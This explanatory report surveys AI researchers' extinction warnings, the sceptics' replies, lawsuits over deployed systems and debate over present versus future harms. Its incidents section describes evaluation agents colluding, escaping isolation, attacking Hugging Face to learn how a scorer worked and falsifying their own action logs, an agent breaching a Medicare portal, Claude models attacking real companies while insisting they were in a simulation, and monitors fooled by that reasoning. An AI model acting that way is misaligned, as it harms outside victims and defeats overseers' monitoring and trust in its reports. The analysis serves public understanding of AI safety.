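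His argument starts with the automation of AI research. OpenAI has predicted that it might be able to automate this research within 18 months, while Christiano's forecast ranges from several months to several years. If the resulting recursive self-improvement is strong enough to overcome diminishing returns and limited computing power, algorithms could improve more in six months than they have in the nearly ten years since researchers invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Developers also train agents to get as much reward as they can, which could motivate the agents to seek power and hide what they have done. Christiano expects that people would permanently lose control of a superintelligence built this way, and that most people could then die. He concedes that the evidence about the strength of recursive self-improvement is "very uncertain", but he thinks recent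 incidents have shown that the worry about reward is more than theoretical.

Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI could lead to human extinction and called that "ridiculously high", according to a Reuters report of 29 September carried by The Jerusalem Post (*AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*). He gave the estimate in one of several video testimonials that the safety nonprofit Palisade Research had collected.

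Christiano went further in November, opening his lectures in Toronto with a warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Wells reports that Christiano meant a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and are in charge on Earth, as humans are now. Even a president who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as an ordinary citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, but he would call it a takeover even if nobody did.

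These estimates are about different outcomes and periods:

| Speaker | Date in 2026 | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | September | AI kills all humans | Ten years | Above 10% |
| Hinton | September | AI causes human extinction | None reported | 10% is reasonable |
| Nanda | September | AI leads to human extinction | None reported | At least 10% |
| Christiano | September | Irreversible loss of control | One year | 4% |
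| Christiano | September | Irreversible loss of control | Three years | 15% |
| Christiano | November | AI takeover | One year | More like 10% than 1% |
| Christiano | November | AI takeover if development is as fast as possible | Three years | About 50% |

Christiano's estimates appear to have risen steeply in two months, but the wording makes it hard to be sure, and his one-year figure may not have changed at all. In relative terms, the September figure of 4% was already closer to 10% than to 1%, since 4% is four times 1% and 10% is only two and a half times 4%.

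The three-year figures differ because the 50% applies only if neither governments nor companies slow development, while the 15% also covers the possibility that they do. If Christiano still believed the 15% in November, he must have thought full-speed development had at most a 30% chance, since 30% of 50% is 15%. He also said the risk would remain "exceptionally high" even if governments intervened. His three-year estimate had therefore probably risen.

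Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, calls him a longstanding believer in this basic view, and he had previously described superintelligent AI as the single most likely reason he would die. His alarm in 2026 came from how close the danger seemed after the progress of the preceding three to six months.

### Capabilities, behaviour, company conduct and competition

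Growing capabilities are the only reason given in both the 2023 and the 2026 warnings. Anyone can test released models, but predicting what their successors will do requires judgement. Company staff see models before release, which may improve their judgement but also makes their claims hard for outsiders to check.

The behaviour of AI systems became a common reason for concern only recently. In *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, an OpenAI researcher with more than fifteen years in the field writes that they had expected language models to become a limited and clearly harmless technology, as earlier kinds of AI had. The researcher now fears that models are becoming so aware of their situation that tests will no longer reveal how they would behave unobserved. Gibbs reported that Christiano made a similar point in Toronto, saying that AI systems already adjust their behaviour to what they think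 an evaluator is looking for. This is a serious problem for safety testing, but it also makes the worry harder to disprove, because a good test result is now only weak evidence of safety. People who share the worry need another way to check whether they are wrong, such as examining a model's internal workings.

Complaints about company conduct are more specific. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks of its models. Several people in the Palisade videos said that AI laboratories celebrate employees who build new models more than those who urge caution. Rosie Campbell, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, said that the organisation was becoming more siloed before she left in 2024 and that this made it harder to influence the technology's direction. Such complaints are about how well companies handle a danger, so they can increase even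 if nobody thinks the danger has grown.

Companies give competition as the reason for their own conduct, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge. Coxon accepted that the company's efforts were genuine, but thought no company could develop superhuman AI responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for both OpenAI and DeepMind, is more critical of the companies. He told Reuters that they exaggerate how far this is a problem of coordination, and that anyone doing something very dangerous should "just slow down". Christiano's position is between the two. He thinks that reducing the risk to an acceptable level requires international coordination, but that developers could already do a lot on their own, including slowing down where necessary. In August, OpenAI stopped training its latest models for two weeks and resumed under tighter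 controls, which shows that a unilateral pause is possible but is little evidence of whether a company could stop for a year.

### Researchers who reject or discount the warnings

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has reached the opposite conclusion from much the same evidence. Axios reported in September 2026 that he regards any probability of an AI catastrophe as a wild guess, but thinks such a catastrophe is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". The risk could still be one that many people would consider serious. Someone who accepted the superforecasters' 4% estimate for a nuclear catastrophe by 2100, and thought an AI catastrophe eight times less likely, would give it a 0.5% chance.

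LeCun has argued for years that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate or survive. In his view, people have such desires because of evolution, whereas engineers choose an AI system's objectives and can build in limits on how it pursues them. He also considers language models a poor route to human-level intelligence, and founded the company AMI Labs to develop a different kind of system.

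Hinton would answer the first argument by saying that an AI system without a drive for power could still seek it if power helps it achieve something else. LeCun can reply that engineers could rule out dangerous means in advance. So their disagreement is largely about whether developers can reliably control what a system pursues. Reward hacking shows that they often fail to do so with language models, which supports Hinton. But LeCun wants to replace those models, and evidence about them is of little use in judging a design that nobody has yet developed to a comparable level.

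The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt the warnings for different reasons. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They mainly argue that inventing a method, turning it into useful products and getting people to adopt those products are separate stages. Factories, for example, took decades to reorganise around electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly too, especially where mistakes are dangerous, which would give society time to notice problems and adapt.

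Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power. They argue that an AI system can do serious damage only if people give it access to important systems, and that a business would normally try it on less important work first. A system that took instructions too literally, like the imaginary AI that turns everything into paperclips, would fail those early trials. If a flaw got through, people could still limit the damage with ordinary safeguards such as monitoring, restricted permissions and automatic cut-offs. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer to make society more resilient, and they worry that restricting powerful AI to a few organisations would concentrate power and create new dangers.

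Two developments since then challenge this argument. Early trials are a less reliable filter if models can recognise when people are testing them. Claude also took over coding at Anthropic quickly, which shows that adoption can be very fast inside an AI company. Slow adoption in hospitals or banks would offer little protection against the danger that Coxon and Christiano describe, because that danger could develop inside a single laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that writing code is unusually easy to automate, and that a system inside a laboratory still needs access to the outside world before it can take over anything. A central question in the dispute is now whether that access is as easy to restrict as they think.

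Narayanan and Kapoor have also argued that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Insurers can predict car accidents from past accidents, and astronomers can calculate the risk of an asteroid impact from known physics, but forecasters of an AI catastrophe have neither a record of similar events nor an established theory. Hinton's remark about wild guesses suggests he would largely agree, yet he wants a slowdown. Uncertainty about the probability is a good reason not to base policy on a precise number, but it doesn't show that the danger is small.

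*Personal Statement on AI Risk*, by an OpenAI researcher, concedes part of the sceptics' case about capabilities, namely that language models need extraordinary amounts of data and learn only superficially after training. The researcher no longer believes that these weaknesses limit the risk much, because models could keep gaining influence over the world despite them. Someone can therefore accept much of LeCun's criticism of language models without sharing his confidence about safety.

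### Are the warnings marketing?

AI companies have warned that their technology could threaten humanity, and sceptics suspect that these warnings are meant to make their products seem all-powerful. The timing in September made this easier to believe, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Coxon's posts also predicted "superhuman systems" that would "revolutionize any field overnight", language that would suit an advertisement.

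Warnings of catastrophe have evidently not frightened off investors, who Kennedy reports bought Anthropic shares despite its chief executive's predictions. The investor Paul Kedrosky compared the mood to "the last plane out of Saigon", with people taking a last chance to make money before something worse happened. Such warnings may therefore do a company little harm or even help it, but that doesn't show that the company issued them for this purpose. Anthropic's plan to caution investors about "catastrophic or existential risks" also has a more ordinary explanation, since American law requires companies to disclose significant risks when they sell shares.

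The marketing theory fits statements by companies better than it fits those of their critics. Coxon accused his employer of acting irresponsibly, and Hubinger said his own employer had no plan for its most important safety problem. Investors may like to hear that a product is powerful, but they are unlikely to welcome news that its maker does not know how to control it. Coxon also said that executives and senior researchers often tone down their fears in the press to sound sensible.

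Critics inside the companies also have something to lose. Coxon gave up his job and his career in the industry. Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would sacrifice his shares for a 1% better chance of survival, and that he and his colleagues were simply scared. Zeteo asked whether they would still make that sacrifice once the share sale had made them rich. The question is fair, because someone who offers to give something up loses nothing until the offer is accepted. Coxon's resignation is stronger evidence of sincerity than Thomas's post. Hinton gave up less than a younger researcher would have, since he was 75 and left Google partly because of his age.

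A personal sacrifice shows that someone is sincere, but sincere people can be wrong. There are also financial motives on both sides. LeCun's company could benefit if investors lost faith in language models. Bengio's nonprofit LawZero, which aims to build trustworthy AI, has received CAN$300 million from the Canadian and German governments, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). Almost every prominent participant has some interest in the outcome, so examining their arguments is more useful than looking for motives.

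### Why vivid cases cannot measure a field

Zeteo listed nine researchers and executives, including Coxon, who had spoken out within 72 hours. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind together had about 26,000 employees on LinkedIn that summer. Employees who were not worried had little reason to say so that week, and journalists had little reason to report it if they did.

The statements were not independent of each other either. Hubinger was replying to Coxon, and Wolfe to Hubinger. A safety nonprofit had collected the videos of Nanda and others. One dramatic resignation can prompt many people to repeat in public what they have believed for years. Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind in June, supported Coxon and added that thinking about how to stop AI from killing everyone had been "literally my day job". Turner's post is evidence of concern, but not of a recent increase in it.

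Press coverage can also make a case sound more extreme than it was. In May 2023 the BBC reported in a headline that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work, but Bengio says he never told anyone that. According to the subtitle of Wells's article on the Toronto lectures, Christiano predicted that AI will probably kill most of us. But in the lecture that Wells quotes, Christiano said that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. The most likely cause of death can still be improbable. If someone had a 20% chance of dying in an AI accident and a smaller chance of dying from each other cause, AI would be the most likely cause, but they would still have an 80% chance of dying from something else.

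A survey could test Wang's remark that the fear is common among her peers. An independent organisation could anonymously survey a random sample of researchers at each frontier company, asking how likely they think AI is to kill everyone within ten years, and repeat the question a year later. Anonymity would matter both to worried employees who fear for their careers and to sceptical ones who don't want to contradict their bosses.

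## Incidents on record and what they show

In the incidents recorded so far, AI systems in ordinary use have hurt far more people than AI systems acting outside human control. Lawsuits over systems in ordinary use involve rejected job applicants, borrowers and several deaths. Victims of the loss-of-control incidents of 2026 lost data, passwords and a good deal of staff time. Researchers treat the 2026 incidents as evidence about mass harm because of how the incidents happened, but they disagree about how strong that evidence is.

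### Deployed systems in court

Workday sells software that employers use to receive and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used it and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied, so a person probably hadn't read the application. In 2023 he sued Workday in federal court in California for discrimination based on race, age and disability.

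Judge Rita Lin let the main claims go ahead in July 2024, on the theory that Workday may have acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Workday had told the court that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period concerned. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates. Workday denies that it does, and says that its customers make the hiring decisions and that its tools assess qualifications, not traits such as race or age. Testing that defence requires comparing similarly qualified applicants, using records that Workday and its customers hold.

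In July 2025 the student-loan company Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle an investigation by the Massachusetts attorney general. The attorney general's office alleged that Earnest's AI model for judging loan applications put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage by using the average default rate at each applicant's college. That rate is a proxy, like cost in the health-care algorithm, and it counts against a reliable borrower whose fellow students failed to repay. Earnest also agreed to new controls on its models, but no court ruled on the allegation.

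Eight American states sued OpenAI in October 2026, after Florida sued in June. According to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the attorneys general allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replies that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections".

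When a death is blamed on a chatbot, the main evidence is often the person's conversations with it. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents found months of exchanges with ChatGPT on his phone and sued OpenAI that August. OpenAI answered in court that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had got around its safeguards. Both sides can quote the logs, but no one can tell from them whether he would have lived without the chatbot.

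### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and data for other developers. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with weaker safeguards than its products have. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the attack on Hugging Face mainly to a research model that OpenAI had never planned to release.

The test consisted of 898 exercises, and OpenAI intended the agents to work alone and offline. Some of the exercises were impossible by accident, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898. Many agents found ways to exchange messages, reach the internet and look for help with cheating instead of giving up. The 198 unsolved exercises made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

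Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigated at OpenAI's offices. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, but they believed an automatic scorer would also check how they had found them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how the answers were found, so the attack could not have raised the agents' scores.

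The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took a limited amount of private data and copied some private test material to a public page. They also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data or its products. *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists the steps Hugging Face took in response, which included replacing credentials, hiring forensic specialists and reporting the attack to the police.

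OpenAI did not stop the attack on Hugging Face. The attack had already wound down, after many of the agents' runs ended, when one of OpenAI's security alerts led staff to the agents on 19 July. In late May, a team at OpenAI had noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related fault in early July did not understand what this meant.

Some agents refused to take part, and one reasoned that the activity was "clearly unethical". Others studied how to alter the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. Their inquiry was limited because they spent only six days on site, OpenAI could redact their report, and they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

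### The Medicare breach and the Claude incidents

Unlike the agents that attacked Hugging Face, the agent that broke into an Australian government website had not been told to hack anything. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, the internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

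Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response from emails and texts that the government released to parliament. OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions" of agent runs. It told the agency responsible on 10 September, by emailing an address for public tips. The news took another nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

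OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage" (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). On 24 September, Hollingworth reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026) that three other government systems may have been compromised.

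OpenAI's disclosure in July led Anthropic to search its own tests, and it eventually found four incidents. In each, Anthropic had given Claude a hacking exercise with a fictional target and told it there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Kept stating that it was in a simulation |
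| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, copied user data in bulk and deleted records | Accepted that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| An internal research model | Broke into outside accounts | Decided at first that the internet was a replica, then stopped when it realised its mistake |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this in depth |

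### Small cases of the feared failure, or bad security?

OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot", and people who already expected a catastrophe agree. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) present the summer's events as a sign that the danger is getting closer. They have a reasonable case because, according to OpenAI, some agents stopped working on their own exercises and began collecting credentials and access that might be useful to the group. The agents did this to pass a test, and the theory of instrumental convergence would predict such behavior even from agents with a goal that harmless.

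Security specialists have mostly drawn a different lesson. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos called the OpenAI case "more of a containment story than an attacker story", and argues in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real* that security basics from the past three decades still decide the outcome. The companies' own findings largely support him. OpenAI says that the monitoring it already used elsewhere would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach if it had been running. OpenAI also found, when it repeated the test with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software, that attempts to compromise its systems could fall more than a hundredfold. Anthropic believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four of its incidents.

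Poor isolation explains how the agents got out, but not why many of them carried on after recognising that they were probably exceeding their instructions. Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), treated the incidents as closer to operational failures because Claude kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. In September Anthropic revised this view, concluding that it had relied too much on Claude's stated beliefs.

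Anthropic based this partly on an experiment in which researchers restarted Claude Mythos 5 from various points in the original incident and edited the evidence available to it. When they made it clearer that the target was real, the model more often acknowledged that it might do real harm, but it behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes the behaviour as two kinds of misalignment: interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and pursuing a task recklessly.

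Better monitoring might not have caught every incident. Anthropic tested several monitors on the incidents, and its new live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour. But another new kind, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the worst incident, because Mythos 5 had concluded that it was in a simulation and the monitor accepted its reasoning.

Training seems to have reduced the problem without removing it. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so the experiment can't show what they would do to a real company.

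Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, take a position between the two camps. They agree with the security specialists that the incidents are primarily a security problem, and would rather address specific dangers, such as cyberattacks, than treat every rogue agent as a potential catastrophe. But they do not think old security methods will be enough as agents improve, and they want companies to be legally liable for what their agents do. They also concede that they were too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions.

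They find it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour became public while agents were still far from doing serious harm and were bad at hiding what they did. This is a fair point about the agents of 2026, and the public reaction has already pushed both companies to tighten their controls. But OpenAI took almost two months to find the Medicare breach, and Anthropic did not find a January incident until August, even though neither company reported that those agents had tried to hide. A more capable agent that did try could go unnoticed for longer.

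The incidents also don't fully support the alarmed reading. They are good evidence that some agents will exceed their instructions and that companies don't realise how much access they give them. They are much weaker evidence that AI systems have the capabilities to undermine human control. Bengio and colleagues consider such capabilities a condition for loss of control. Once OpenAI's staff understood what was happening, they began shutting down the runs. People could still regain control, so none of these events met the Singapore Consensus's strict definition of loss of control.

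### METR's review of the catastrophic risk

The facts about these incidents aren't enough to estimate how likely a catastrophe is. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. Their best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training.

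The distinction affects how long the conclusion will hold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) begins its case with the claim that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harmful things without being caught. If that is true, even a badly misaligned model would probably fail before it caused a catastrophe. But developers are working to make models more capable, so safety will decline unless something else replaces this protection. Anthropic also lists the possibility that relevant capabilities will change suddenly as models grow.

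Jurkovic and colleagues doubted that a replacement was ready. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that their own methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

Their review was fairly brief and relied on a single source, the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication, though it redacted nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They also published harsh criticism of the company, which makes it less likely that they gave a low estimate to please it.

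There are signs that the margin is already narrowing. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary, notes that Anthropic had raised its rating for this kind of risk from "very low" to "low" since its previous report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November and based on much better access to the company's data, considers a different danger, AI speeding up AI research. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

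"Low" is also a judgement, not a measurement. Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or only taught it to do well on the tests.

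### Why counting incidents cannot settle the comparison

It is hard to tell which problem is larger or growing faster by counting incidents of each kind, first because it is unclear what counts as one incident. Anthropic counts seven runs as four incidents, because four of the runs attacked the same company. The attack on Hugging Face could be one incident or 700. If Workday's software turned out to discriminate, that could be one incident, one for each employer, or one for each of the millions of people it might have affected.

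The number of reported incidents also depends on how hard people look. Anthropic first searched 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. It later found a fourth in a set of transcripts that the first search had missed. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. A company that never searches will report no incidents, so ranking companies by reported incidents would partly measure their honesty and effort. For the same reason, part of the jump in 2026 must come from companies starting to look.

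The share of test runs that produce an incident depends on how often the tests give a model internet access and no legitimate way to finish its task. Anthropic's first search found six runs in which a model had broken into real systems, according to TechSpot, or about one in 23,500. Yet when researchers recreated the circumstances of Mythos 5's incident, the model took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts. These figures can both be right because most test runs never create such a situation. The low rate would rise if companies gave agents more access and harder tasks.

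Fairness failures are also easier to miss because a rejected applicant sees only the rejection, while a company whose servers have been attacked has logs, security staff and a motive to investigate. Mobley became suspicious after more than 100 rejections, but someone turned down for three jobs would have no reason to suspect the software. Unfair treatment may be visible only when someone compares thousands of applicants. ProPublica could check COMPAS because it obtained the scores and the arrest records, but most private employers and lenders publish nothing similar. When cases settle, as Earnest's did, the public never learns whether the allegation was true.

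Public collections of incidents have the same gaps. The AI Incident Database, which draws largely on news coverage, has an entry for the Medicare breach (AI Incident Database's *Services Australia*). Journalists around the world covered that breach, although the agent apparently saw no personal data. An applicant who is turned down for a job because of a biased score will rarely make the news, so such a database probably understates ordinary discrimination. It can also overstate harm, since it may include allegations that later fail in court.

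No mass harm through loss of control is on record, but that is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. If the chance of a catastrophe were the same every year, an annual chance of 26% would still leave about a 5% chance of ten years without one (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). Statisticians usually treat only results less likely than that as surprising, so ten years without a catastrophe would not rule out even a one-in-five chance each year. Real AI systems also change from year to year, so the early years are weak evidence about the later ones. An extinction could never appear in the record, because nobody would be left to record it.

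Engineers in other fields partly solve this problem by learning from near misses. When a fault occurs at an American nuclear reactor, the regulator can estimate how likely it was to damage the core, given the safeguards that were still working. That estimate relies on detailed models of the reactor and long experience of how often pumps and valves fail. Nobody has a comparable model of the steps between an AI agent that breaks into a company to cheat on a test and one that people can no longer stop. Until someone does, how much weight researchers give the events of 2026 will depend largely on what they already believed about those steps.

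## Whether concern about mass harm displaces attention to present harm

Some AI ethics researchers argue that warnings about extinction distract people from the harms that AI already causes. If so, the public would worry less about present harms, researchers would study them less, and governments and companies would do less to prevent them. Experiments on members of the public provide little evidence that the warnings reduce worry about present harms. Research on the dangers of advanced AI has grown much faster than research on fairness and similar problems, which has probably grown too. The evidence for displacement is strongest in policy, where some prominent reports and rules on AI safety leave out discrimination.

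### The case for calling it a distraction

In March 2023, within days of the open letter calling for a pause in AI training, Gebru, Bender and colleagues, who had written the "Stochastic Parrots" paper on language models, replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023). They objected that the letter steered debate towards imaginary "powerful digital minds" and addressed none of the ongoing harms. The harms they listed included exploited workers, stolen data, synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but thought that hype overshadowed them.

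They also complained that describing AI as a mind with its own aims makes the software seem responsible for the damage, when "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders". They wanted laws requiring companies to document and disclose their training data and model designs, and they wanted the people most affected, such as gig workers and artists, to have a say.

A June 2023 editorial in *Nature*, headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", took a similar position. *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) quotes the editorial's claim that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies because it "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry".

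Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres developed the argument in a 2024 paper, which Jaiswal (2025) summarises in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. They trace the push for artificial general intelligence (AGI) to a group of ideologies, including longtermism, that they connect with twentieth-century eugenics. They also argue that a system that is supposed to do anything has no defined use, so nobody can design appropriate tests for it. Yet a company that describes its AGI work as a safety project can present itself as humanity's protector while releasing such systems. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from the research institute that Gebru founded, describes this as using the language of safety "to evade accountability". The history of these ideologies may explain why some people want to build AGI, but it doesn't show whether warnings about extinction take anything away from work on present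 harms.

The claim that concern about mass harm displaces attention to present harm is most persuasive when it does not assume bad faith. News coverage, research money and legislative time are limited, and possible human extinction is a more dramatic subject than a flawed loan model, so even sincere warnings could draw attention away from present harms. Companies would have a reason to welcome this, because a hypothetical danger requires fewer immediate changes to their products.

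*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* questions each causal step in the claim that concern about mass harm draws attention away from present harm. For example, investment in AI and talk of existential risk both increased in 2023, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both. Even if the talk did attract investment, more investment would not necessarily reduce efforts to deal with present harms. These objections show that the claim needs more evidence than two things happening at the same time, but they don't refute it.

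Some critics now make a milder version of the argument. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) of AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies the social effects of automated systems, write in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* that they take long-term risks seriously too. They object to extreme optimism and extreme pessimism about AI, which they think weaken its governance.

### Public attention

The best test of the first prediction is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), in which Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses, recording them before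 collecting the data, which makes it harder to select convenient results afterwards.

One group read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about AI's immediate risks, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines, all in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in writing would not affect the results.

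Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely each harm was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the average rating compared with the control group. The adjusted p-value accounts for the large number of tests, and researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as good evidence of a real effect.

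| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
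| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more likely to believe that AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Six of the seven ratings for immediate harm also rose, although only one of these increases was statistically significant. The ratings should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms. Participants in the third experiment considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

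The exception is the perceived impact of immediate harm, which fell by 0.42 points in the second experiment, just short of the usual threshold for significance. The larger third experiment did not reproduce the fall. Its margin of error includes a drop of about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale, but not one of 0.4. Participants rated one statement about each kind of outcome in the second experiment and all of the statements in the third, which may have affected their answers. Any distracting effect on the average reader is therefore probably small.

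However, the participants were members of the public, not researchers choosing a project or legislators choosing a bill. They read five headlines once and answered immediately, so the experiments can't show what years of such coverage would do.

The ratings also did not require participants to choose between harms. Someone could give both extinction and biased software nine out of ten, but a legislator with time for one hearing has to pick one. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants to rank outcomes and let them sign a petition for responsible AI, which are closer to real choices, but they judged the distraction claim by the separate ratings.

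Similarly, if a newspaper prints a story about extinction instead of one about biased software, its readers learn less about bias, even if the extinction story doesn't change their existing worries. The table compares people who read about extinction with people who read nothing, so it can't show this effect. Comparing the extinction readers with the group that read about immediate risks would be a better test.

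*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human-like, similarly concludes that the experiments are evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals. It considers the effects on funding, expertise and regulation unresolved.

AI researchers did not seem distracted from present harms either. In the University College London survey, a year after the extinction statement, slightly more of them named bias than existential risk as their main worry. But a single survey can't show whether bias had been a more common main worry before.

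### Research effort

Counting papers can show whether researchers have turned away from present harms, but the answer depends on what counts as safety research.

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) defined AI safety broadly. They searched two databases of mainly peer-reviewed research for AI papers that used words such as "safe", "robust" or "aligned", and followed references from 11 influential works. After screening 2,783 papers, they kept 383 and sorted them into eight types of risk. The most common type was noise and outliers, such as mislabelled data that makes a system less accurate. The least common was undesirable behaviour, which included the few papers that discussed existential risk directly.

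They conclude that safety research is much broader than preventing existential catastrophe. If so, more money for "safety" need not mean less for everyday problems. But their method favoured this result. They searched for "robust", which brings in a lot of ordinary engineering, and left out online forums and most preprints, where much of the work on loss of control appears. Their search also ended in November 2023, before most of the recent growth.

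*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. A paper counted as safety research if it focused mainly on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse and loss of control. It counted as ethics research if it focused mainly on harms to people and groups, such as discrimination or loss of privacy. Robustness was a separate category, so many papers in the 2025 review would not have counted as safety research. By this definition, safety research grew from 0.5% of all papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, overtaking ethics research.

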